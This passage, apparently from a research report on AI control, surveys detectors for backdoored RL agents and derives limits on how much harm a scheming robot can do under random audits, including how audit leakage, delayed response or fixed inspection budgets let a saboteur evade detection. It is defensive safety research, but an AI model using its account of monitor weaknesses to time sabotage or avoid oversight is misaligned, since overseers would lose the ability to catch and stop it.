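In these rounds, the labelled agents and the test agents usually came from the same process, so any side effect of planting a backdoor would be present in both. This is the most important fact about the rounds for the question of carry-over. Colorful Memory may also have had the flaw in the example above, since its clean agents may have trained for less time than its backdoored ones.

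### Detectors that read the weights

Weight analysis compares the weights of clean and backdoored networks without running the agent. TrojAI teams used the average and extreme weights in each layer, the eigenvalues of weight matrices, and how sharply the training error changes when the weights change slightly.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried something simpler. They listed the weights of many labelled networks in the same order and kept the 1,000 that best separated clean from backdoored. They then fitted a logistic regression,

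suspicion = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of kept weights, w determines how much each one counts, and b is a constant. This got an AUC of 1.00 in the LavaWorld round and 0.89 in the Randomized LavaWorld round, where the best competing entry got 1.0.

Huster and colleagues had expected backdoored networks to have larger weights, because a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction. In a set of image networks, the weight sizes of backdoored and clean networks overlapped almost completely. Yet a classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately got 64% right. They say they have no strong justification for why such features work, so it isn't clear what the classifier picked up.

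The hidden units of a network can come in any order, so the same skill may end up in different places in two networks that started from different random weights. Huster and colleagues sorted the weights by size to deal with this, which raised the AUC for one set of image networks from 0.54 to 0.87. TrojAI's RL agents also started from random weights, but for them the method worked at least as well without sorting. Some of the weights that distinguish backdoored agents were apparently in the same positions in agents trained separately, probably because a network's inputs and outputs keep their order even when its hidden units don't. Those weights might reflect an attraction to lava or be a side effect of training on two rewards at once.

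The classifier did worse when the test networks differed more from the ones it was trained on. When Huster and colleagues trained it on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another, the sorted version scored between 0.83 and 1.00, but they had planted both triggers in the same way. In a TrojAI round on object detection, the test networks had different triggers from the labelled ones and came from a different distribution, and the AUC fell to 0.52. The best entry in that round, which searched for the trigger instead, got 0.93.

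A scheming robot would differ from the labelled examples in far more than its trigger. The method also needs about 50 labelled networks to work well, and nobody has 50 networks confirmed to be scheming. Of all the detectors here, this one seems the least likely to perform as well on real schemers as it does on planted backdoors.

### When the original is available

The clearest evidence that planting a backdoor leaves traces comes from networks whose starting weights are known. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when they had fine-tuned all the models in a round from the same source model, meaning they had trained copies of it further. A detector can then subtract the source's weights and examine only what the later training changed. In Huster and colleagues' tests on question-answering networks, this subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

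A red team that backdoors the deployed robot by training it further creates the same situation, because the owner still has the original network and can subtract it to isolate what the red team changed. If the deployed robot were itself scheming, the owner would have no clean original to subtract.

This can't explain TrojAI's high RL scores, however, because those agents had no common source. If traces left by planting the backdoors caused those scores, they must have been a different kind of trace.

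### Detectors that search for the trigger

A defender can also try inputs in a simulator until the agent misbehaves, leaving the weights alone. *Plan2Cleanse* does this with a tree search like the ones Go programs use. In a two-player game, it builds sequences of opponent moves, scores each by how much reward the suspect agent loses, then tries more moves close to the best ones so far. An older method, PolicyCleanse, trains a network to find the damaging moves.

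The researchers ran each method from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each, and counted how often it found at least one working trigger. In a humanoid race, the tree search succeeded 99.7% of the time and PolicyCleanse 60.9%. With four-legged ants, the figures were 94.6% and 59.5%, so PolicyCleanse was hardly better than random moves, which succeeded 58.6% of the time. In the hardest test, a simulated mobile network with a backdoor that rarely responded to its trigger, the tree search succeeded 73.5% of the time and PolicyCleanse 12.1%. The tree search found no triggers in clean agents.

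The method looks only at behaviour, so traces that a planted backdoor leaves in the weights can't directly inflate the result. But it needs a simulator and, according to the paper, can miss rare triggers. It also relies on some fairly short sequence reliably setting off the failure. A scheming robot might wait until the camera was broken, the load was valuable and the guard had gone home, and the simulator would need to include all three conditions.

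The search also needs a way to detect misbehaviour. The default measure is lost reward, which would miss the robot that delivers more parcels by cutting across the walkway. *Plan2Cleanse* lets the defender substitute another measure of failure, but then somebody has to list the harms in advance, as they would for a harm function.

### Detectors that watch the agent at work

Other detectors run alongside the agent and look for a change. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) begins with a defence that cleans the agent's observations by removing whatever doesn't fit normal play. In the Atari game Breakout, this defence removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen. It failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall of bricks, which looks like an ordinary part of the game.

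They then looked inside the network of an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. The trigger was again a cross of lava squares. They worked out each neuron's normal range from 10,000 episodes without the trigger, leaving out the top and bottom 2%. The detector raised an alarm if too many neurons left their range during an episode. It caught 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3% of normal ones.

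This is good evidence against the worry that planted backdoors make detectors look better than they are, because the detector never learned from a backdoored example and the trigger blended into the scene. But it comes from a single backdoored agent. Lava crosses are also rare, so the neuron activity may have been a response to an unfamiliar scene rather than a sign of upcoming misbehavior. Showing the same cross to a clean agent would help distinguish these explanations.

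*BehaviorGuard* uses the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions. Let pₖ be the probability of action k at one step, and let μₖ and σₖ be its average and standard deviation in clean runs. The drift at that step is

D = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)².

If a robot normally turns left with probability 0.20, give or take 0.05, and that probability jumps to 0.35, this action alone adds ½ × 3² = 4.5 to the drift. The detector combines the average drift over an episode with the share of steps where the drift is unusual, and its alarm threshold is set so that 5% of clean runs exceed it. Its AUCs were above 0.90 on four Atari games. On three two-player games, where it also used the rate at which drift changes, its AUCs were 0.96 to 0.98, and it caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1%.

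The paper argues that backdoored agents drift even when no trigger is present, because the harmful training conflicts with the normal training. If that is right, the detector is partly measuring a side effect of planting the backdoor. An attacker that switched between two separate networks would show no such drift before the trigger appeared. The direction of the effect also varied between games. Backdoored agents' drift scores were more widely spread than clean agents' in Breakout but more concentrated in a sumo game. Nobody knows which way a scheming agent would drift, if it drifted at all. The method also needs a clean baseline, which a robot that had always been scheming couldn't provide, and the researchers haven't yet tested it on attackers that deliberately keep their drift low.

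*PolicyGuard* compares the suspect agent's behavior with its own earlier behavior. The defender runs the agent for 20,000 episodes in an environment without triggers and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty rises when the agent later behaves differently than it did in those episodes. The average AUC was 0.856 on three Atari games where the trigger was a patch of pixels, and 0.859 on four two-player games where the trigger was the opponent's moves.

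The paper acknowledges that the detector needs a clean environment and has been tested only in simulation. False alarms would also be a problem, because the detector wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps against a newer attack. For a robot that acts five times a second, that averages about one false alarm every two seconds.

The attacks were also easy to notice because the harmful policies in the two-player games tried to lose as quickly as possible. A pursuer that repeatedly came close to surrounding its target but never did would look much more like a normal agent, and so would a warehouse agent that carried out sabotage carefully.

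### Backdoors without any harmful training

*PolicyGuard* also comes closest to testing this worry directly. In a second version of each attack, the researchers used an if-statement to switch from the agent's network, which had nothing harmful trained into it, to a separate harmful policy. The table gives average AUCs for both versions.

| Detector | Trigger | Backdoor trained in | Backdoor hard-coded |
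|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Pixels | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| STRIP | Pixels | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SCALE-UP | Pixels | 0.841 | 0.476 |
| PolicyCleanse | Opponent's moves | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | Pixels | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| SHINE | Opponent's moves | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| *PolicyGuard* | Pixels | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| *PolicyGuard* | Opponent's moves | 0.859 | 0.878 |

Four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SCALE-UP, dropped to chance. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by finding small changes to the input that flip the agent's choice. STRIP and SCALE-UP alter the observation and check whether the output stays suspiciously constant. SHINE and *PolicyGuard*, which use the record of what the agent did, did not get worse.

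The drop is probably partly due to trained backdoors also reacting to near misses. Some of TrojAI's agents misfired on wall patterns that resembled the trigger, and a search can follow such partial reactions towards the real trigger. A hard-coded attack uses an if-statement, which reacts only to an exact match. Some of the drop may also have a technical cause. The researchers had to use a different version of Neural Cleanse for the hard-coded attacks, and it scored exactly 0.500 in all three games, which suggests that it returned no usable answer.

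The result shows that a detector can score as high as 0.90 almost entirely because of how the attacker was built. These four detectors might still detect a scheming agent, since it would also differ from the hard-coded attacker. Its hostile behaviour would be part of its own network and would presumably leave some trace there.

It also affects the red team's choice of attacker. An attacker built from two networks and a switch is a poor test of a detector that inspects the network, because anyone who opened the file would find the second network.

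### Backdoors that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop similar weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, without anyone planting them. For example, an image network may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures always showed them together. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Some of the programme's methods could also help find these flaws, so those methods must respond to something other than whether a flaw was planted.

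RL agents have weaknesses of this kind that nobody planted. The runner in You Shall Not Pass fell over when its opponent lay on the ground, and KataGo lost to the ring attack. It is therefore a little surprising that *Plan2Cleanse* found no triggers in clean humanoids from the same family of games. The races it tested may be harder to exploit. Its search of 1,000 episodes may also have been too short, since Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps.

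Natural trojans can make a detector look worse than it is, because a test counts every alarm on a "clean" agent as a mistake, even if the agent has a real flaw. These trojans are still a weak substitute for scheming. The runner that falls over doesn't fall to achieve anything, and it doesn't choose when to fall. A method that finds such accidents could miss an agent that waits for a good opportunity.

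### An experiment that could settle it

The experiments so far mostly compare clean agents with agents whose harmful behavior was planted, so planting and harm vary together. Separating their effects would require testing agents whose harmful behavior was not planted and agents whose planted behavior is harmless.

The Absent Supervisor environment could supply both. Agents that always train with the supervisor present would be the clean group. Agents that train with the supervisor present only half the time would be the unplanted cheats, since they learn the forbidden shortcut under the ordinary rules. A third group would have a conventional backdoor, in which a coloured wall triggers the shortcut. A fourth group would get the same coloured wall and the same kind of altered training, but would learn a harmless response to the wall, such as pausing for one step. All four groups should have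 the same amount of training and be about equally good at the normal task.

The experimenters would build a detector from the clean and conventionally backdoored agents alone, and then run it on the other two groups.

| Flags the unplanted cheats | Flags the harmless planted agents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It responds to the harmful behaviour |
| No | Yes | It responds to traces of planting |
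| Yes | Yes | It responds to any agent with two modes of behaviour |
| No | No | It has learned this particular backdoor |

This would take little extra work, since the weight classifier needs about 50 labelled agents and the Randomized LavaWorld round alone had 296. The unplanted cheats are much simpler than a scheming robot because they react to one visible cue and don't involve planning. A detector that missed them would be unlikely to catch more sophisticated behavior.

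The harmless planted agents would be useful even without the rest of the experiment. A team that already builds backdoored agents can make them just by changing the reward. If the team labelled them as clean when training a detector, signs of planting would no longer help the detector tell backdoored agents from clean ones.

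## How much harm can any agent do before a monitor notices?

The third way to build an attacker is to train it with the monitor present. This can teach it to avoid alarms, but the measured harm still depends on how well the training went. For some monitors, evaluators can calculate a limit on harm that holds for every possible policy, without training an attacker. The backdoor detectors have no such limit because their error rates come from tests on particular attackers.

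### An audit with an exact answer

Suppose the robot carries out 1,000 tasks in a week and can sabotage any of them. Each sabotage ruins one parcel, which counts as 1 unit of harm. The warehouse audits each task with probability 5%, and the robot can't tell whether a task will be audited until it has acted. If the robot sabotages an audited task, the warehouse always detects it and stops the robot permanently.

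Let aₜ be 1 if the robot sabotages task t and 0 otherwise, and let Bₜ be 1 if the warehouse audits that task. The robot can base aₜ on everything that has happened so far, but Bₜ is a fresh random draw, independent of the robot's choice. So

E[aₜBₜ] = 0.05 · E[aₜ].

Summed over all the tasks, the expected number of catches is 0.05 times the expected number of sabotages. The first catch ends the robot's career, so the expected number of catches is just the probability of a catch, which can't exceed 1. Therefore

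expected harm = (probability of a catch) / 0.05 ≤ 20.

No policy can do more than 20 units of harm on average. A robot that sabotages every task does almost exactly 20. One that stops after ten sabotages has a 40% chance of being caught and does 8 units of harm on average. One that accepts only a 10% risk of being caught is limited to 2 units, and choosing which tasks to sabotage doesn't help, because every task carries the same 5% risk.

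The limit of 20 units is an average, and the harm in a single week can be greater. A robot that sabotages every task will ruin more than 60 parcels in nearly 5% of weeks because, by chance, none of the first 60 is audited. The limit also rises if audits miss some sabotage. If they miss 40%, each sabotage is caught with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the limit becomes 1/0.03, or about 33 units.

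### One large act

Now suppose the robot can also pull over a rack and ruin 500 parcels at once. An audit after the event can only prevent a second rack from falling, so the expected harm is 500 units. Even if audits happen before the act and can block it, the expected harm is still 0.95 × 500 = 475 units. The general argument still holds, but with 500 units per act it gives a limit of 500/0.05 = 10,000 units, which is too high to be useful.

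Auditing limits harm because a saboteur who acts repeatedly risks being caught each time, but a single large act has to succeed only once. The warehouse can partly fix this by setting the chance of an audit at 5% for each unit a task puts at risk. A task that could ruin three parcels is then audited with probability 15%, and the limit of 20 units still holds by the same argument. But a task that could ruin 20 parcels already needs an audit every time, so the rate can't rise any further for tasks that put more at risk. For the rack, the warehouse would have to check at least 96% of the dangerous moves in advance to keep the expected harm down to 20 units, and bolting the racks to the floor seems better than relying on those checks.

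Large harms that take many steps are much less of a problem. If the robot needs ten sabotages to do its 500 units of harm, it completes them all without an audit 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it needs a hundred, it succeeds 0.6% of the time, and the expected harm from reaching the goal is about 3 units.

### Inspectors with a fixed budget

People who inspect nuclear plants have worked on this kind of problem for decades. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the field to arms control studies in the 1960s. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may want to break the rules. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish these games from ordinary quality control, where faults are accidental.

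The version closest to the warehouse is in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*. The inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, the inspectee can commit one violation per period, and the game ends when an inspection coincides with a violation. One motivating example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. If a catch ends the game but brings no further penalty, the inspector's best strategy is to make every set of m periods equally likely. With equal rewards, the expected number of successful violations is then at most

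(n − m)/(m + 1).

For 1,000 tasks and 50 audits, this comes to 950/51, or about 18.6 violations, not counting the one the inspector catches. Counted the same way, the random 5% audit allows 19, which is close even though the calculation is quite different.

The inspector's best strategy in this game doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded or how much each is worth, as long as any penalty for being caught is proportional to the reward at stake. This is useful in a warehouse, where the operator won't know what happened during unaudited tasks.

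A fixed budget has a serious drawback, though, because the inspectee in this game can count past inspections. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector announces the strategy and commits to it, the inspectee behaves legally for as long as any inspections remain. In the warehouse, the robot would pass all 50 audits and then sabotage every remaining task. The average harm is still 18.6 units, but the warehouse never catches the robot. With independent draws, the risk of discovery always rises in proportion to the harm, so they seem clearly better for a warehouse that wants to know whether its robot is hostile.

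### When faults also happen by accident

It is optimistic to assume that an audit always recognises sabotage, because parcels also break by accident and a crushed box may look the same either way. Suppose 2% of parcels normally arrive broken and sabotage raises this to 3%. A monitor that counts broken parcels can then raise a false alarm about an honest robot or miss a saboteur. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

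The monitor calculates the likelihood ratio for a record of deliveries, which is the record's probability under sabotage divided by its probability under honest work, and raises an alarm if the ratio is above a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this rule has the lowest miss rate of all rules with the same false alarm rate. Here each broken parcel multiplies the ratio by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and each intact one multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The ratio therefore depends only on how many parcels broke, so the best monitor counts them.

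To get both error rates down to 5%, the warehouse needs about

n = [1.645 · (√(0.02 · 0.98) + √(0.03 · 0.97)) / 0.01]² ≈ 2,600 parcels,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. An honest robot would break about 52 of these and a saboteur about 78, so the monitor raises an alarm at 64. The saboteur does about 26 units of harm in the meantime. Smaller increases take longer to detect, and the total harm by then is larger:

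| Fault rate with sabotage | Parcels needed | Extra broken parcels by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 760 | 15 |
| 3% | 2,600 | 26 |
| 2.5% | 9,500 | 47 |

At 1,000 parcels a week, the 3% test takes two and a half weeks. If the warehouse runs it over and over, each honest robot will set off about one false alarm a year, and a fleet of 100 will set off about two a week that someone has to investigate.

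The test also requires inspecting every parcel. If the warehouse inspects only 5% of parcels and can't tell sabotage from accidents, it must handle 52,000 deliveries to collect 2,600 inspections. That takes a year, during which the saboteur breaks 520 extra parcels. At the same inspection rate, an audit that could recognise sabotage limited the harm to 20 parcels.

All this assumes that the normal rate is 2%, but small samples give only imprecise estimates of that rate. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measured how often an AI agent did damage on tasks such as correcting a contract price. The agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs of one task, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3.5% to 29%. On several tasks it did no damage in 8 runs, which still allows a rate of up to 37%. The warehouse's baseline has to come from an honest robot, and even 2,600 of its deliveries would be enough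 to estimate the 2% rate only to within about half a percentage point, which is half the difference the test is supposed to detect.

### Choosing when to do the damage

A saboteur can vary its fault rate from week to week, so it isn't obvious that one total count is still the best test. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, studied this problem for nuclear plants. At the end of each period, the inspector compares the amount of material that should be there with the measured amount. The difference is never exactly zero, because measurements have errors, and an operator who wants to divert material can split the theft across periods in any way.

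They treat this as a zero-sum game in which the inspector picks a test with a fixed false alarm rate and the operator picks a diversion plan. If the errors are normally distributed, the inspector's best test adds up the differences over all the periods and ignores when they arose. With a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of detection against the worst plan is

Φ(M/σ − 1.645),

where M is the total amount stolen, σ is the standard deviation of the summed measurement error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A theft of one σ leads to an alarm 26% of the time, and a theft of 3.29σ leads to one 95% of the time. This holds for every way of dividing up the theft, so the inspector doesn't have to guess the plan.

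The result assumes that the operator commits to a plan at the start and that it doesn't matter how soon the inspector finds out. Both assumptions fit a robot badly. When Avenhaus and Zamir let the operator give up after a suspicious first measurement and made early detection valuable, the equations for even two periods could only be solved numerically. A scheming robot that could observe its own fault record would be in that harder game.

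Nuclear inspectors also have deadlines, based on how long it would take to turn each kind of material into bomb parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates these times, and Avenhaus and Krieger give a range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. A test that takes two and a half weeks may be acceptable for broken parcels, but the deadline for a falling rack is a second or two.

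### A limit on every monitor

If a monitor sees only which parcels broke, even a large neural network trained on delivery records can't get by with far fewer than 2,600 parcels, because the Neyman-Pearson rule is already the best one. Real records also include images, times and routes, and nobody can write down the exact likelihood ratio for them. In such cases, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still limits how well any monitor can do, without requiring anyone to find the best one.

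Let P be the distribution of records from an honest robot and Q the distribution from a saboteur. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how different they are:

KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The inequality is

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½ · e^(−KL(P, Q)).

The proof starts from the fact that a monitor must either raise an alarm or not on each record x, so its errors there have a total weight of at least min(P(x), Q(x)). Let m be the sum of these minimums over all records. The corresponding maximums add up to 2 − m, which is at most 2, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives (Σ√(PQ))² ≤ 2m. Jensen's inequality gives Σ√(PQ) ≥ e^(−KL/2). Squaring this and combining it with the previous inequality gives m ≥ ½ · e^(−KL).

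For independent parcels, the divergences add up. Each parcel contributes about 0.00194 when the fault rates are 2% and 3%. For the two error rates to total 10%, the sum has to reach ln 5, or about 1.61, which takes at least 830 parcels. So no monitor could get both error rates down to 5% from the fault record before a saboteur with a 3% fault rate had broken about 8 extra parcels. The best test needs 26 extra broken parcels, so the inequality is loose by a factor of about three here, but it can be used without finding the best test.

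Doing better than this requires giving the monitor new information. A camera on the gripper could make sabotaged deliveries much easier to distinguish from honest ones, which would raise the divergence per parcel. If sabotage leaves no trace in anything the monitor receives, P and Q are identical, and the monitor can't do better than guessing, however much computing power it has.

### Using a ceiling in a control evaluation

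The audit argument gives an upper bound of 20 on the worst-case harm, H*, and therefore on the harm from a scheming robot, H_s. The red team's own figure couldn't provide an upper bound. This bound doesn't depend on the red team's skill, the training algorithm or the starting weights.

The answer also doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that if the inspector assumes illegal behaviour, the best inspection plan depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To work out whether inspections would deter the operator, the inspector must also know how much the operator gains from success and loses if caught. A control evaluation can do without these values, which nobody knows for a scheming agent.

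The ceiling of 20 units also helps to judge a trained attacker. If the saboteur averages 12 units of harm over many simulated weeks, a better attack policy could add at most about 8. If it averages 1, either training failed or the ceiling is far above the true worst case. The ceiling can easily be too high. For example, if only ten of the week's tasks offer any chance of sabotage, no policy can do more than 8 units of harm, but the simple argument still gives 20.

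An average above the ceiling would be more alarming, because it would mean that one of the assumptions is false. The red team needs enough runs to rule out chance. Weekly harm from a robot that sabotages everything has a standard deviation of about 19.5 units, so an average over 100 weeks has a standard error of about 2 units. An average of 22 could be luck, but an average of 35 would almost certainly mean that something is wrong with the audits or the simulator.

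### Assumptions that can fail

The audits have to be secret. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, measure leakage by D, the largest difference that an audit makes to the probability of anything the agent could observe before it acts. D is 0 if the agent can't tell whether it is being audited and 1 if it always knows. They prove that audits at rate ε can underestimate an agent's rate of violations by as much as (1 − ε)D. They also simulated the extreme case of an agent that always knew. It attempted violations in 79.2% of episodes, but the audits gave an estimate of 0.0%.

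By the same reasoning, leakage raises the warehouse's ceiling. The robot can sabotage unaudited tasks at a rate up to D higher than audited ones, so the ceiling goes from 20 to 20 + 950D units, or 115 when D = 0.1. Doubling the audit rate to 10% lowers it only to 100, because most of the harm now comes from the leak.

Zhu, Zuo and Sun also note that a simple remedy is to audit after the agent has committed to an action. If the warehouse makes its random draw only once the parcel is on the shelf, the robot has nothing to detect beforehand. This works well for broken parcels but not for the rack, where the check has to come before the robot acts.

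The miss rate has to be for the kind of sabotage the robot chooses. Suppose audits miss 40% of sabotage on average because they always find crushed parcels and never find swapped labels. Audits would never catch a robot that only swaps labels, so its ceiling is 1,000 units, not 33. Evaluators should use the highest miss rate among the kinds of sabotage they care about, but they can measure it only for the kinds they think to test.

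The warehouse also has to act on the audit at once. If the result takes a day to reach a manager, the robot can sabotage another 143 tasks, which raises the maximum to 163.

Finally, the first catch has to stop the agent permanently. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* studies a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its violation, which the regulator then has to detect again. A robot is in a similar position if it returns to work after a repair that leaves its aims unchanged. If the warehouse permanently stops the robot only on the third catch, the ceiling on harm is 60 units.

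A fleet raises the ceiling in the same way. A hundred robots with a limit of 20 each could do 2,000 units of harm, unless the warehouse responds to the first catch by stopping every robot that runs the same policy. In that case the ceiling returns to 20 plus whatever harm the other robots do before they stop. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises a result of Avenhaus and colleagues on how to divide inspectors' effort when they can't cover everyone properly. The inspector should pick one inspectee at random and concentrate on it if each extra hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and spread the hours evenly if each extra hour adds less.

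## Does a trained attacker find the worst case?

For some monitors, such as the random audit, the red team can calculate the maximum harm directly. For most safeguards, it knows only how much harm its trained saboteur caused, and RL doesn't guarantee that the saboteur found the best attack. Researchers have measured how much trained attackers miss in games where the maximum gain can be calculated exactly. The attackers often come close to that maximum, but one missed nearly a third of the possible gain, and no one could have detected this from its score alone.

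### Why the result is a lower bound

A trained saboteur can't do more harm than the worst case H*, but it may do much less, so a successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If a saboteur ruins 40 parcels a week, the worst case is at least 40 (give or take sampling error), even if the red team trained it badly. If it ruins none, the worst case could still be 100.

In game theory, the policy that the red team is looking for is a best response. Let v(π, σ) be the attacker's expected score when it plays policy π against a fixed opponent σ. The best response to σ is

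b(σ) = the policy π with the highest v(π, σ),

and the exploitability of σ is

v(b(σ), σ) − v*,

where v* is the score the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly.

Suppose σ plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always paper, which wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, for an average of 0.25 per round. Perfect play by both sides averages 0, so the exploitability of σ is 0.25. A perfect player, who picks each move a third of the time, can't lose on average but also averages only 0 against σ, because it doesn't take advantage of how often σ plays rock.

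In a control evaluation, the safeguards take the place of σ and harm takes the place of the score, so the best response causes exactly H*. The exploitability of the safeguards would be H* minus the harm that the best possible safeguards would let through. An owner needs H* to decide whether to run the robot, though the exploitability would be more useful for deciding whether better safeguards are worth buying.

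### Poker games with known answers

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compared trained attackers with exact best responses. Its attacker combines a neural network with tree search, much like the later Go adversaries, and can query the fixed player's policy while it searches. Because the attacker can't see the fixed player's cards, the search tries out possible hands and favours those that would probably have led the fixed player to act as it did.

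They started with two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker. In Leduc poker, a player can face only 936 situations. The fixed opponents were a player that moved at random and one that they had trained briefly with an ordinary RL algorithm. They then moved to a version of Texas hold'em with about 44 trillion situations. That game is too large to search exhaustively, but the exact best response is easy to compute against very simple players, such as one that always calls. They also ran an older attack, local best response, on this game. It searches only a short way ahead and evaluates the rest of the hand with a hand-made poker rule, which assumes that the opponent will call every bet.

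The table gives each attacker's gain as a share of the exact best response's gain.

| Game | Fixed player | Neural-network attacker | Hand-made heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 94% | Not tested |
| Liar's Dice | Trained by RL | 97% | Not tested |
| Leduc poker | Random | 86% | Not tested |
| Leduc poker | Trained by RL | 93% | Not tested |
| Large poker game | Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
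| Large poker game | Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Large poker game | Random | 99% | 65% |

The 86% in Leduc poker is a little worrying, because the game is tiny and the opponent is very weak. A version of the attacker that stored its estimates in a table instead of a network reached 99.6%. Most of the shortfall therefore probably came from the network's approximations, and a saboteur for a real robot would also have to use a network.

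In the large game, neither attack was reliably stronger. The heuristic did well against the player that always calls because its assumption about that player was exactly right. Beating the random player takes planning several steps ahead, which the heuristic doesn't do. A red team that used only one method would have missed about a third of the possible gain against one of the players. Running both and keeping the higher score would have recovered about 99% or more of the possible gain every time.

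Timbers and colleagues also note that, in some earlier tests, the heuristic did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also raise. Extra options can't hurt a true best response, which can ignore them, but they can hurt an imperfect attacker. A red team that adds actions to make its saboteur more realistic may therefore measure less harm, even though the worst case has stayed the same or risen.

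A strong player was also a poor substitute for a dedicated attacker. Against the RL-trained player, a nearly perfect player won only 30% of the maximum possible winnings in Leduc poker and 87% in Liar's Dice. Like perfect play in rock-paper-scissors, its strategy was very hard to beat but not aimed at exploiting an opponent's weaknesses.

### Chess and Go

The same attacker had mixed results against Timbers and colleagues' own trained copies of AlphaZero. In Go, it learned to beat AlphaZero no matter how deeply AlphaZero searched, although it took longer to find the exploit when AlphaZero searched more deeply. The exploit relied on much the same scoring technicality as the first attack on KataGo.

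In chess, the attacker learned to exploit AlphaZero as it was after 50,000 training steps, but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. It missed ways to beat those versions that clearly existed, since even with search, AlphaZero couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5 (levels start at 0). Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won early on and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest first training its network to predict the results of AlphaZero's games against itself.

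Cost may also have played a part. The experiments used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day, and the team didn't tune the attacker's settings against AlphaZero because that would have been too expensive. Many red teams will also find such tuning too expensive.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) has a milder version of the problem with Solly, an agent that plays a bluffing game called Liar's Poker. Trained attackers won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but good attacks also become harder to find as Solly improves, and the scores don't show how much each effect contributed. The researchers therefore treat the scores as lower bounds on how exploitable Solly is.

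### Failures that almost never happen

An attacker that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from, and an evaluator looking for a rare accident has much the same problem. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. The typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who picked starting poses at random would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid's whole training took.

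Their solution was to learn from weaker versions of the same agent, since the humanoid fell often early in training. They recorded the starting pose, how far training had got and whether the humanoid fell. They then trained a network to predict the probability of a fall from the pose and the stage of training. To test the finished humanoid, they sampled many starting poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

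This took about 33 episodes instead of 110,000. It took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. In a driving simulator, the number of episodes before the first crash fell from about 1,000 to 5. Replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training is a simpler method, but it typically needed 10,000 episodes, and it found no falls for one of the five humanoids. That humanoid had learned to handle the exact poses it had practised but still fell from others.

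The method assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictor doesn't need to estimate how often the final agent falls, as long as it ranks the poses roughly correctly. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The assumption is reasonable for clumsiness, since a pose that is awkward for a beginner is probably still awkward for an expert, but it is much less reasonable for sabotage. If a robot became hostile late in training, the predictor would have no earlier sabotage to learn from, and the robot's early accidents would be of little use in predicting where it would choose to attack.

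A red team can still use the method on its own saboteur. If the saboteur can pull over a rack only when the top shelf is full and the floor has just been washed, ordinary test weeks may never include that combination. The red team could learn which starting conditions to try by running weaker saboteurs, or the same saboteur against weaker safeguards.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Testing mostly dangerous situations makes failures look far too common. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimated failure rate is

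(1/n) · Σ c(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where n is the number of test runs and c(x) is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the floor is wet in 1% of normal shifts, and the red team makes it wet in half of 1,000 test shifts. The saboteur pulls over a rack in 10 of the 500 wet shifts and in none of the dry ones. Each success counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.02% of normal shifts. Random testing would take 5,000 shifts on average to produce one success.

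For the humanoid, this approach needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. The main danger is that the predictor assigns a very low risk to some kind of failure. The test then rarely includes that kind of failure, and the estimate will usually be too low.

### One policy or every policy

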